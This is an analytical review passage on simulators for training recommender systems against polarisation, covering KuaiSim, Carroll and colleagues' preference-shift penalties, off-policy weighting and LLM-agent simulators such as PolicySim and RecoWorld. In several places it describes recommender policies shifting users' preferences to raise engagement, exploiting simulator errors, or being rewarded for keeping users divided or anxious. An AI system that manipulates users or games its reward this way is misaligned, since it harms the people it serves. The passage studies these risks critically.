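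*KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) built a simulator from records of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The data cover 1.4 million interactions between 27,077 users and 7,551 videos. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, predicts clicks, likes, comments and several other reactions. Separate modules, much of which the designers set by hand, determine when a user leaves and how many days pass before the user returns. Each user starts with a stock of patience that runs down faster when the recommendations are poor. No user stays away for more than ten days, because the data contain almost no gaps longer than that.

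Given one video that a user clicked and one that the user did not, KuaiSim assigns the higher click probability to the clicked video about 72 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and four older simulators that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt on the same data achieved 67 to 69 per cent. KuaiSim is a real improvement, but it is still often wrong, and small errors at each step can add up over a long horizon.

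Si and Wei (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* that KuaiSim's simulated clicks varied little from one user to another, although likes varied more. A policy trained for clicks in this simulator would therefore gain little from learning who the user is. They also rewrote the rule for when users leave, so that a user's patience falls by 2 after a set of items that gets no positive response and by 1 or 0.4 after one that does. Changing these numbers changes how long a simulated session lasts, regardless of what the logs contain.

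The same issue affects a recent attempt to reduce filter bubbles. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) combined a language model that chooses video categories with a reinforcement learning policy that chooses videos within them. They tested the method in KuaiSim on two datasets from Kuaishou, with sessions of at most 20 interactions, and added a boredom rule that shortens the session whenever consecutive lists repeat a category. The closest rival on total reward, DNaIR, includes diversity in its reward.

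| Dataset | Method | Interactions per session | Reward per interaction | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand | Language model planner | 17.2 | 0.72 | 12.3 |
| KuaiRand | DNaIR | 13.5 | 0.72 | 9.8 |
| KuaiRec | Language model planner | 16.4 | 0.64 | 10.5 |
| KuaiRec | DNaIR | 13.1 | 0.71 | 9.2 |

The planner's whole advantage comes from longer sessions, since its reward per interaction is no higher than DNaIR's on either dataset. It is designed to avoid overused categories, so it is well suited to the boredom rule, which the researchers added themselves and which penalizes repeated categories. Their direct evidence on filter bubbles comes from a single simulated user, who saw no repeated category in three rounds. A feed with that much variety in its categories could still show only one side of politics.

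### Learning how preferences change

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues tried to learn how recommendations change what users want. They represent a user's hidden preference $u$ as a direction on a circle, and each item $x$ as another direction. Engagement is $u \cdot x$, which is 1 when the two directions match and -1 when they are opposite. A slate is a mix of items, and the user picks from it according to

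$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, u \cdot x}$$

where $P(s=x)$ is the item's share of the slate $s$ and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what they like. Suppose half the slate matches the user's preference and half is its opposite. With $\beta = 1$ the user picks a matching item 88 per cent of the time, and average engagement is 0.76. With $\beta = 4$ the user almost never picks the wrong item, and average engagement is nearly 1.

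The model has to assume this choice rule, because it never observes preferences. After each step, a transformer outputs a belief $b_t(u)$, which is a probability for each preference the user might have next. The choice rule converts the belief into a prediction:

$$P(x_{t+1}) = \sum_u b_t(u)\, P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, u)$$

Training raises the probability that the transformer assigns to the user's actual choice. Carroll and colleagues trained it on 7,500 histories of ten steps each and checked its predictions on another 2,500. It had to use the shifts in choices within a history to infer how preferences change, because they gave it no rule for this.

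To predict how a new policy would affect a user, the researchers start from the user's history, let the new policy choose a slate, and draw a choice from the model's prediction. They add the slate and the choice to the history and repeat. They use many such runs, called rollouts, to forecast how preferences would change under a policy that nobody has deployed.

When Carroll and colleagues gave the model a moderately wrong choice rule, its predictions were still close to the best possible, though a larger error made them worse. A wrong rule also made the model worse at predicting choices in the 2,500 held-out histories, so a platform could compare several rules and keep the one that best predicts such choices. But different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same choices, and a platform couldn't tell them apart this way.

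The remaining question is which changes to discourage. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define bad changes. They instead choose two baselines that they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them. One is the user's initial preference, $u_0$. The other is the preference $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call a natural preference shift. With equal weights, the penalised objective is to maximise

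$$\sum_t \big( x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}} \big)$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks. Suppose a policy has turned a user's preference right round and now shows only matching items. Each item earns 1 for engagement but loses 1 by the standard of the initial preference, so the conversion no longer pays.

Both baselines are crude. If a teenager discovers chemistry through good videos, their preferences have moved away from both baselines, and the policy that recommended the videos would be penalised. Random recommendations also depend on what creators have uploaded, which may be lopsided. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless policies.

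They trained the policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. In the first set of experiments, the policies trained directly on the users whose behaviour the model was meant to learn.

| Policy | Engagement | Value by initial preference | Value by natural preference | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
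| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the policy with a long horizon pushed users' preferences into one small region and got the most engagement. The penalty raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Since the penalised policy was trained on the combined score, the higher score mainly shows that the training worked. The loss of engagement would be smaller for a platform whose present recommender is myopic, at about 8 per cent, from 5.71 to 5.28.

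### When the learned model was wrong

The second set of experiments is closer to the proposal. Carroll and colleagues trained long-horizon policies in the learned simulator, then tested them on the original users. They also used the simulator to predict the results of the policies trained on the original users.

| Penalty | Trained on | Predicted engagement | True engagement | Predicted combined score | True combined score |
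|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Original users | 5.58 | 7.49 | 8.91 | 6.33 |
| No | Simulator | 6.49 | 6.40 | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Yes | Original users | 5.42 | 5.28 | 14.87 | 16.05 |
| Yes | Simulator | 5.78 | 5.48 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The penalised policy did almost as well after training in the simulator (15.52) as after training on the original users (16.05). The simulator also correctly ranked both penalised policies above both unpenalised ones, which is the result Carroll and colleagues emphasise.

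The unpenalised policy from the simulator is more worrying. Its predicted combined score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. Nearly all of the error came from the natural preference shift, which the model predicted to be 1.48 when it was actually -1.83. The model predicted engagement almost perfectly. A platform could therefore find that the simulator closely matched real engagement and still be badly wrong about how far the policy had shifted people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been.

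The table also shows training exploiting model error. Of the two unpenalised policies, which were trained for engagement, the one trained in the simulator scored higher there, but the other got more engagement from the original users. The simulator also ranked the two penalised policies, which were trained for the combined score, in the wrong order, again placing the one trained in it first. This error was small, probably because the penalty kept users close to the path they would have followed under random recommendations, and much of the simulator's training data came from nearly random policies.

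The "original users" were simulated too, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check a model's estimate. The experiment therefore tested whether one program could learn the behaviour of another. Carroll and colleagues adapted the simulated users from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold, given what they expect to see. They also made the users choose most consistently in one region of the circle, so that a policy could gain by moving them there. They expect real people to be more complicated, and modelling them to require much more data, from more varied policies.

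### Correcting for what the old policy showed

Logs cover only the items that an earlier policy showed, and users respond to only some of those. *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with song ratings from Yahoo. About 25 per cent of ratings were the maximum of 5 when users chose which songs to rate, but only 2.6 per cent were when Yahoo asked users to rate randomly selected songs. A user model fitted to ratings of songs that users chose will therefore predict far too high a rating for a typical song.

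The standard correction weights each rating by one divided by the probability that it appears in the log. Suppose 20 fans of a song would rate it 5 and 80 other people would rate it 1, so the true average is 1.8. If half of the fans rate it but only 5 per cent of the others do, the log contains ten 5s and four 1s, with an average of 3.9. Weighting each 5 by 2 and each 1 by 20 recovers the 20 fans and 80 others, which restores the average to 1.8.

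Huang and colleagues built one simulator with this correction and one without, trained a policy in each, and tested both policies in a third simulator built from the randomly selected songs. The correction raised the accuracy of predicted clicks from 76 to 89 per cent. During training, the policy in the uncorrected simulator seemed to be doing better because its simulated users clicked more, but the policy trained with the correction did better in the main test. On a smaller dataset about coats, the correction did not improve click accuracy, but the policy trained with it still did better.

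The correction can also do harm. In artificial data with only a little bias, the policy from the corrected simulator did worse over ten recommendations than the policy from the uncorrected one. A rating with a 1 per cent chance of appearing counts a hundred times, so a few unusual people can distort the model. The probabilities are also estimates, and weighting cannot help if the old policy never showed an item to a certain kind of user. The simulated users' tastes did not change during these tests. The correction improves the estimate of what people like now, which is only a starting point for predicting how a feed will affect them.

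Better data would reduce the need for weights. For the KuaiRand dataset behind KuaiSim, Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds. *KuaiRec* (2022) collected the reactions of 1,411 users to almost all of 3,327 videos. Such data include people's reactions to items that a recommender normally wouldn't show them. However, a platform can learn little from one random video in an ordinary feed about what would happen if the whole feed changed for a year. To learn that from data, it would have to assign different policies at random and wait, which would mean running the long live experiment that the simulator was supposed to replace.

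### Beliefs and slow effects

The KuaiRand fields listed in the appendix to *KuaiSim* include clicks, likes, follows, comments and forwards. None of them records what a viewer believes. Carroll and colleagues use their choice rule to infer a "preference" instead, but this is only whatever best explains the user's next choice, and they acknowledge that it does not capture long-term preferences. Training the model to predict survey answers as well would help, but a platform would need to repeat the survey for the model to learn how those answers change.

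Short histories also make slow changes in users' behavior hard to detect. Suppose a user starts with a 0.40 chance of clicking on partisan videos, and each one they watch closes a thousandth of the remaining gap between that chance and 0.75. After ten videos the chance is 0.4035, and after a thousand it is about 0.62. To detect the change after ten videos reliably, a researcher would need to compare roughly 300,000 users who saw partisan videos with 300,000 who did not. A large platform has enough users for that, but KuaiRand does not. Even with enough users, data on the first ten videos can't show whether the effect keeps building or whether people get bored after fifty.

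Platforms have longer histories, and these would help. But over two years a platform changes its algorithm many times, elections take place, and teenagers grow up. A model fitted to those histories could easily count the effects of all this as effects of the feed.

### Hedging against a wrong model

If no single user model is reliable, designers can train a policy against an ensemble of models, each fitted from different random starting values or on a different part of the data. They reward the policy for the models' average prediction minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models predict that a feed with a few debunking videos will reduce belief in a conspiracy theory by 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3 points. For a feed of nothing but debunking, they predict reductions of 40, 35, 5, -10 and 30. The second feed has a higher average, 20 points against 2.4, but its standard deviation is 19 against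 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1.9 for the first feed and 0.8 for the second, so training favors the first.

The penalty works when the models' predictions for unfamiliar feeds differ, but models fitted to the same logs may all make the same mistake. If all five extrapolate a trend from small doses to large ones, their predictions will be similar and the penalty will be close to zero.

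Designers can also vary the simulated users deliberately. In *SARDINE*, Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2024) offer nine simulated environments that differ in features such as boredom, the influence of items on users and the amount of noise. They want to find out which methods keep working when the assumptions change. They do not try to model the human mind realistically, and they warn that success in a simulator cannot guarantee success on a live platform.

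Training on varied users requires deciding how to combine their results. Suppose that right-wing items harden half of the strong-left users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator and moderate the other half, by 5.5 per cent per item. In a run of 30 items, the plan that starts with 11 right-wing items now averages about 10 clicks, against 12 for an honest feed, so tampering no longer gains clicks. In a run of 300 items, however, a policy that starts with 12 right-wing items averages about 139 clicks, against 120 for the honest feed, because the extra clicks from the hardened users outnumber those lost from the others. Scoring each policy by its worst result across the two kinds of user would favour the honest feed again, because the tampering policy gets only about 62 clicks from the users who moderate.

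A more cautious remedy is to penalise slates that the old policy would rarely have shown. A platform could still try new ideas by moving away from the old policy gradually. It would deploy a slightly different policy, collect new logs, refit the model and repeat. If debunking videos make up 5 per cent of a feed and each round can at most double their share, reaching 80 per cent takes at least four rounds. Four rounds would take one to two years if users have three to six months to adapt in each. This seems a reasonable pace for so large a change, but it gives up much of the speed that made simulation attractive.

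### A city in which users affect one another

KuaiSim and the model by Carroll and colleagues simulate each user separately, so neither can represent persuasion between friends. Such persuasion is also hard to identify from logs. If two friends start watching the same conspiracy channel, one may have persuaded the other, or the recommender may have shown it to both because they already had similar tastes.

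Recommendations can affect other people without persuasion. When one person follows a recommendation to a restaurant, everyone else there meets a slightly different crowd. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated recommendations of places to eat in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. The simulation took 4,000 residents per city (8,000 in Chicago) from phone location records, kept the times of their real trips, and repeated their six-month schedules for about three years. A recommender chose where they ate, within a realistic distance and each venue's capacity, and retrained every week on the previous four months of visits.

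Their measure of segregation compares the people around a resident with an even mix of four income groups:

$$\text{segregation} = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(|e_1 - 0.25| + |e_2 - 0.25| + |e_3 - 0.25| + |e_4 - 0.25|\big)$$

where $e_1$ to $e_4$ are the shares of the resident's exposure that come from each group. An even mix gives 0, and meeting only one group gives 1. Someone whose exposure is 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent scores 0.27. In Boston the average for residents' real visits was 0.291.

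| What the recommender relies on | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Venues left without visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's own visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| Similar venues | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| Similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Everyone's movements | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |

The recommenders ranked in the same order in all four cities, with the more accurate ones leaving people more segregated. The most accurate one raised segregation 15 to 21 per cent above its real level. People tend to return to familiar places, so a recommender that sends them back predicts past visits well and also keeps them among the same crowd. About three quarters of the increase came from weekly retraining, whose effect a test on past visits cannot detect. Four recommenders are too few to establish a general law, but the mechanism is plausible and could apply to news as well as restaurants.

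Weng and colleagues then tested a remedy that involves no reinforcement learning. They re-ranked each list using

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{original score} + \lambda\times\text{bonus for venues with few visitors}$$

with both parts scaled to the same range. In Boston, they chose the largest tested $\lambda$ that cost each recommender no more than 15 per cent of its accuracy. The number of venues without visits fell by 54 to 75 per cent. Segregation fell by 7 per cent for the recommender based on residents' own visits and by 14 and 4 per cent for those based on similar venues and similar people. It rose by 1 per cent for the one based on everyone's movements.

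Simple re-ranking is a useful standard for the proposal to meet. It has one adjustable number, so an engineer can try a dozen values and inspect the results. Tuning one number also leaves far less room to exploit errors in the simulator than training a neural network with thousands of parameters. To be worth the trouble, a policy trained by reinforcement learning would have to beat re-ranking by more than the simulator's likely error.

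The simulated city is simplified. In the main experiments, residents follow every recommendation, although the recommenders ranked the same in Boston when residents followed only a quarter to three quarters of the recommendations. Residents' tastes don't change, and people who share a restaurant with richer or poorer people may not talk to them. The simulation's outcome depends on where people are, which phones record directly, so it avoids the hardest part of modelling polarisation.

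### Training from logs without a simulator

The main alternative to a simulator is off-policy training, which improves a new policy using records of real people's reactions to an old one. YouTube has used it for its recommendations. *REINFORCE*, the algorithm that RecSim NG used, normally requires the policy to collect its own data. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that can learn only from existing logs, and so multiplies each term in the update by a weight. For a single step, the weight is

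$$\omega_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the old one. If the new policy would show an item ten times as often as the old one did, each record of that item counts ten times.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. The old policy shows the worst item most often, with probability 10/55, and the best one least often, with probability 1/55, for an average reward of 4. Without weights, the new policy favours items in the middle, because they combine a fair reward with plenty of records. Its average reward is 5.5, the same as choosing at random. With weights, it finds the best item and earns 10. A further correction, for systems that show several items at once, stops the policy from concentrating entirely on one item. The survey reports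 that each of these corrections improved a real system in live tests.

A major advantage of off-policy training is that it has no user model whose errors a policy could exploit. But it becomes unreliable over long horizons, because the weight for a whole session is the product of the weights for its steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to show each item, a session of 10 items has a weight of 1,024, and one of 30 items has a weight of more than a billion. A few sessions with very large weights can then dominate the result. Engineers can limit the correction to the current item or a few steps, but this ignores most of the influence the new policy would already have had on the user. That may be tolerable for clicks, but not for slow changes of opinion, which result from that accumulated influence.

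Polarisation is harder still, because the logs don't contain opinions and the outcome belongs to a whole population. A platform's records therefore give only one example of it, the history of one society, and weighting needs several examples so that some can count more than others. Off-policy training is the better choice for engagement or for keeping subscribers, but a reward based on polarisation still seems to need a simulator. Logs could at least help reject bad simulators, since a platform can estimate a new policy's short-term engagement from weighted records and compare it with the simulator's prediction. The learned model of Carroll and colleagues would have passed such a test for the unpenalised policy trained in it, even though it overestimated that policy's combined score by more than half.

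## Simulated users built from language models

A user model fitted to clicks can learn which videos people watch, but it usually cannot distinguish a calm argument from an insulting one. A large language model can, because it processes the words, so researchers have begun to simulate users by asking a language model what a particular person would do on seeing a particular feed. *PolicySim* also trains a recommender policy on these simulated users, with social goals in the reward, which makes it the closest existing match to the proposal.

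### How a language model plays a user

An LLM agent is a simulated user whose actions come from a large language model. A program gives the model a profile (who the user is), a memory (what the user has seen and done) and a feed (the posts available to the user), and the model returns an action. For example, the profile might describe a retired engineer who distrusts the government, the memory might list the last few posts he liked, and the feed might include a claim that the moon landing was faked. The model might return that he finds the claim silly and scrolls past it.

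*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a platform that simulates X or Reddit with up to a million agents. At each three-minute time step, the program activates each agent with a probability that depends on the hour of the day and, where real data exist, on that user's past habits. In the version modelled on X, a recommender then picks some popular posts from accounts the agent follows and some posts from other accounts, chosen to match the agent's interests. The language model receives these posts with the agent's profile and memory, and returns a short reason and one or more of 21 actions, such as liking, reposting, commenting, following, muting or doing nothing. The program saves the result, and other agents may see it at the next step.

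Much of this behavior is still hand-written. In OASIS, every agent is instructed that most of the time it will not feel like reposting or liking anything, so a sentence in the prompt helps determine how active the simulated society is.

### What the words add

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* tests whether a post's wording affects how much it changes agents' opinions. Agents who opposed remote work saw a post in favour of it. One version made its case politely, and the other added a sentence saying that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention. On a scale from -1 to 1, the polite post moved opinions towards the sender's by 0.23 on average, and the rude one by 0.06. The polite post moved 53 per cent of agents towards the sender's opinion, compared with 27 per cent for the rude one.

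A numerical model that represents a post only by its position would treat a civil and an uncivil version of the same post as identical. A policy trained on LLM agents could learn to select the civil version, which is close to Stray's suggestion of selecting for civility as well as diversity.

The researchers also tested how three language models react to posts across the whole range of opinions.

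| | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves further to its own side after an opposing post | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Agent changes its opinion at all when the two are at opposite ends | 17% | 24% | 8% |
| Average change in opinion per post | -0.029 | -0.001 | +0.022 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose how often opposing posts harden simulated users' opinions, and that assumption determined what their policy learned. When a language model simulates the users, the frequency depends on which model the designer picks. This is an improvement only if the model reacts as people do.

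The last row of the table shows that GPT-4.1-mini drifts towards supporting remote work by an average of about 0.02 per post. The test covered every combination of sender's and recipient's opinion, so an unbiased user would show no average change. A policy trained to raise support could therefore succeed partly by showing these agents more posts, even if the posts were not persuasive.

### The cost of a simulated click

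A hand-written user model computes whether a user clicks with a few arithmetic operations, while an LLM agent has to run a language model with billions of parameters. *SUBER* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, 2024) presents an environment for training film and book recommenders. A language model rates each recommended item and the rating is the reward, so the model has to run once for every recommendation.

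The largest OASIS run simulated a million agents for 60 steps, or three hours of simulated time, and took up to a week on 24 A100 processors, which are common in AI research. An ordinary agent had a 1 per cent chance of being active at each step, so it was active 0.6 times on average during the run. The run was far too short to show effects that take months to appear.

Smaller simulated societies run faster, but hardly fast enough for reinforcement learning. On four A100s, an OASIS step took about 50 seconds with 1,000 agents and 15 minutes with 10,000. At that speed, a training round the size of those in the RecSim NG experiment (1,000 users for 100 steps) would take about 83 minutes, and a thousand rounds would take about 58 days. With 10,000 agents, a thousand rounds would take nearly three years. More and newer chips would shorten these times, but researchers also need to repeat the training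 with different penalties, random starting values and user models.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, run time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one. Designers can save computation by using a smaller language model or by letting one call stand for a whole group of similar users. In *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (2024), a language model analyses the items, then a combination of logical rules and statistics generates the users' reactions with less computation. This looks like the most practical option for long training runs. The simulated reactions depend on a post's content only through the features the language model extracted, so a policy could not learn from a nuance that the analysis left out.

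### Training a policy in PolicySim

Most LLM agents rely on instructions to behave like social media users. PolicySim instead trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on real behaviour from Twitter in 2020. The sample contains 924 users interested in politics and about 20,000 tweets. A language model used each user's posts and account data to write a profile of their likely identity, interests, posting style and habits of interaction.

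Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict what a user with a given profile did in response to a given event, including the text of any post. In direct preference optimisation, it then compared the real response $y^+$ with an alternative $y^-$ that the untrained model had produced for the same situation $x$. This stage minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

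where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after the fine-tuning stage, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. In words: make the real response more likely, relative to where it started, than the artificial one.

After both training stages, the agents chose the same action as the real user 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for the same model without this training and 36.1 per cent for random choice. Training with either stage alone reduced accuracy to about 54 per cent. The researchers then tested the agents on data from Weibo, a Chinese platform, without retraining them. A language model rated their suitability as simulated users at 69.9 out of 100, compared with 52.1 for the untrained version.

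To track opinion, a language model reads each agent's history and labels its stance on the topic as -1, 0 or 1. The simulator smooths these labels to reduce mistakes:

$$s_t = 0.8\,s_{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar{s}_t$$

where $\bar{s}_t$ is the new label and $s_t$ the score. An agent that switches permanently from -1 to 1 has a score of -0.6 after one round and doesn't pass zero until the fourth. The topic was legislation against abortion, with support counting as positive. As the simulation ran, the agents received news from the summer of 2022, when the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights.

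The policy is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options using information about each one. When it adjusts recommendations, each option pairs one user with one post. A neural network predicts the reward of each pairing from the user's profile and memory and the post's text. A second network predicts how far off that prediction will be. The policy ranks pairings by the sum of the two predictions, so that it also tries pairings whose reward the first network may have underestimated.

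The policy also takes account of the user's social surroundings, through what the researchers call message passing. It converts each user's profile and memory into a list of numbers $X$ and blends it with the average for linked accounts, $\bar{X}_{\text{linked}}$:

$$X_{\text{new}} = \gamma X + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{X}_{\text{linked}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on the user's own data, not a discount factor. The Twitter sample has only 302 follow links, so at least 320 of the 924 users start with none. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how much the network helps, even though agents can follow one another during a run.

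### Two goals and their results

The policy's first goal was more contact across viewpoints without more hostility. When an agent reacts to a post, the policy earns

$$r = \frac{|s_{\text{sender}} - s_{\text{reader}}|}{2}\; h\; \max(0,\,1-4\tau)$$

where $h$ depends on the type of reaction and $\tau$ is the toxicity of the reaction, from 0 to 1, according to an automatic classifier. A reaction with a toxicity of 0.25 or more earns nothing.

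The other goal was to reduce misinformation. For this goal, the policy controls exposure, the probability that a given user's posts reach others. It loses a point when a user becomes misinformed and gains one when a misinformed user stops being misinformed. At the start, 20 per cent of the agents posted a false claim about a gun registry and Barack Obama.

The researchers compared their policy with two simpler bandit algorithms. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the option with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. UCB (upper confidence bound) favours options that could plausibly be the best.

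| Policy | Contact across viewpoints | Toxicity | Average stance | Spread of stances (standard deviation) | Misinformation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 4% | 0.056 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 40% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 26% |
| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 30% |
| PolicySim | 56% | 0.039 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 24% |

PolicySim clearly learned from the simulated feedback and did best on everything its rewards measured. Contact across viewpoints rose from 4 to 56 per cent of interactions, toxicity fell by about 30 per cent, and the false claim spread less than under any other policy.

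It did not reduce polarisation. The spread of stances rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.48, although the researchers write that it fell. UCB did bring opinions closer together, reducing their variance from 0.22 to 0.12, with nearly as much contact across viewpoints. A platform that wanted less issue polarisation would choose UCB from this table and then have to deal with the extra toxicity. In a separate comparison with an older simulator, HiSim, the researchers count a wider spread of stances as a success because it preserves diversity, which is inconsistent with counting a narrower spread as a success here.

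The change in average stance is more troubling. Under PolicySim's policy, the simulated population moved 0.36 points towards supporting laws against abortion, on a scale spanning 2 points, although the reward did not favour this shift. The cause may be a bias in the language model, which could add up over many interactions, as GPT-4.1-mini's drift on remote work would. A platform that shifted real voters' views this much while trying to encourage dialogue would face a scandal.

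The misinformation result has a simpler weakness. Exposure control applies to users rather than individual posts, so limiting the reach of someone who shared the false claim also hides everything else that person writes. The reward doesn't measure engagement or penalize silencing people, so a policy that hid every post on the platform would earn a high reward for stopping the claim from spreading.

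### What a bandit leaves untested

PolicySim describes its method as reinforcement learning, but the method is a contextual bandit, which covers only part of what the proposal needs. A contextual bandit estimates only an action's immediate reward, whereas full reinforcement learning also counts the action's effect on later rewards. If a provocative post from the other side gets a good reaction now but makes the reader ignore such posts afterwards, the bandit will show it anyway. It can detect later that the reader has become unresponsive, because the reader's memory is part of its input, but it doesn't account for that effect when choosing the post.

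In return, the bandit gets a separate reward for each pairing of user and post, so it doesn't have to learn about a hundred thousand slates from one score for the whole society. This is possible because PolicySim's goal, unlike polarisation, can be split into individual interactions. Nobody in this line of work has yet trained a policy on LLM agents with a population-level measure of polarisation as the reward.

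A longer horizon could also make PolicySim's reward dangerous, because the reward grows with the distance between sender and reader. If a reader at -0.5 responds to a sender at 1 with a toxicity of 0.04, the reward is 0.63 (taking $h$ as 1). If both later moderate, to -0.25 and 0.25, the same response yields only 0.21, so depolarisation cuts the reward by two thirds. The bandit cannot plan around this, but a policy with a long horizon could learn to keep its users divided so that contact between them continues to produce high rewards. A better reward would fix the distance between users at its value at the start of the run.

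The tests also do not cover the later steps of the proposal. The researchers trained and tested the policy on the same kind of agents, built from one three-billion-parameter language model. To find out whether the policy had learned about people or only about that model, they would at least have to test it on agents built from a different one. They compared several models for realism, so they already have the components for such a test.

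### Longer horizons, with retention as the reward

Researchers who plan over longer horizons with LLM users have mostly had commercial goals. Corecco and colleagues designed SUBER for long-term rewards, but those rewards are ratings of films and books. SUBER represents changes in users' interests partly by adding random noise to the ratings, and a policy cannot learn to cause random changes. *More Than a Score* (2026) has simulated users explain in words what they think of a recommendation, and uses the explanation to improve the next one. The explanation is more informative than a number, but it still concerns what the user likes.

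*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Meta, describes the most complete design. A simulated user goes through a list of items one at a time. For each item, the language model reasons about how the user would respond, picks an action (such as clicking, watching for a number of seconds, skipping or leaving) and updates the user's "mindset". In one illustration, GPT-4.1 plays a 30-year-old man who likes deep-sea fishing. He watches a lobster-fishing video for 20 seconds, and by the second hairstyling video he expects fewer recommendations of that kind. A user who is about to leave can give an instruction, such as asking for more interesting content, and the recommender responds with a new list.

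The design treats this exchange as a reinforcement learning problem over many turns:

$$a_t \sim p_\phi(a \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The state $s_t$ is the user's mindset. The recommender, with parameters $\phi$, chooses a list $a_t$, and the language model, with parameters $\theta$, determines how the list changes the mindset. The reward is retention, meaning longer sessions and shorter gaps between them. Liu and colleagues report no experiments, but they propose checking the simulator by giving human annotators the same starting lists and comparing their sessions with the simulated ones.

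RecoWorld would supply the long horizon that PolicySim lacks, but its reward would strongly encourage user tampering. If the language model predicts that anxious or angry users keep scrolling, training will favour lists that make simulated users anxious or angry. Liu and colleagues also suggest that creators could use simulated audiences to test reactions to controversial material before publishing it. The same structure would work equally well with a social goal in the reward, and substituting one would require only a small change to the code. It would be harder to ensure that the language model correctly predicts how users' mindsets change.

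### Comparing policies without training one

Most studies with LLM agents compare a few finished policies instead of training a new one, because comparing them takes far fewer runs. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), for instance, compares several candidates in simulation before testing on people.

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated 500 users with profiles from a large survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each feed had five posts from accounts the user followed and five from strangers. The basic version chose the strangers' posts by popularity.

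Three familiar problems appeared. Agents mostly followed their own side. On average, about 92 per cent of links stayed within a group, which corresponds to an E-I index of -0.84 (links between groups minus links within them, divided by the total). Attention was very unequal, with a tenth of the posts receiving 90 per cent of the reposts. Agents with more partisan profiles also had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

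Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, running each five times.

| Version | Most followers | Most reposts | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | 203 | 243 | |
| Chronological posts from strangers | 56 | 57 | Partisanship more closely linked to influence |
| Less weight on popular posts | 132 | 121 | No measurable change in segregation |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change in anything |
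| Posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | Partisanship less closely linked to influence; slightly more links between parties |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More following and reposting |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

None of the modified versions worked well. The chronological version reduced inequality sharply but gave partisan users relatively more influence, and field studies suggest that such feeds also reduce engagement. Selecting for empathy and reasoning, which Larooij and Törnberg call bridging, improved the E-I index to -0.74, but one of the five runs of the basic platform had also reached that value. At -0.74, about 87 per cent of links are still within a group.

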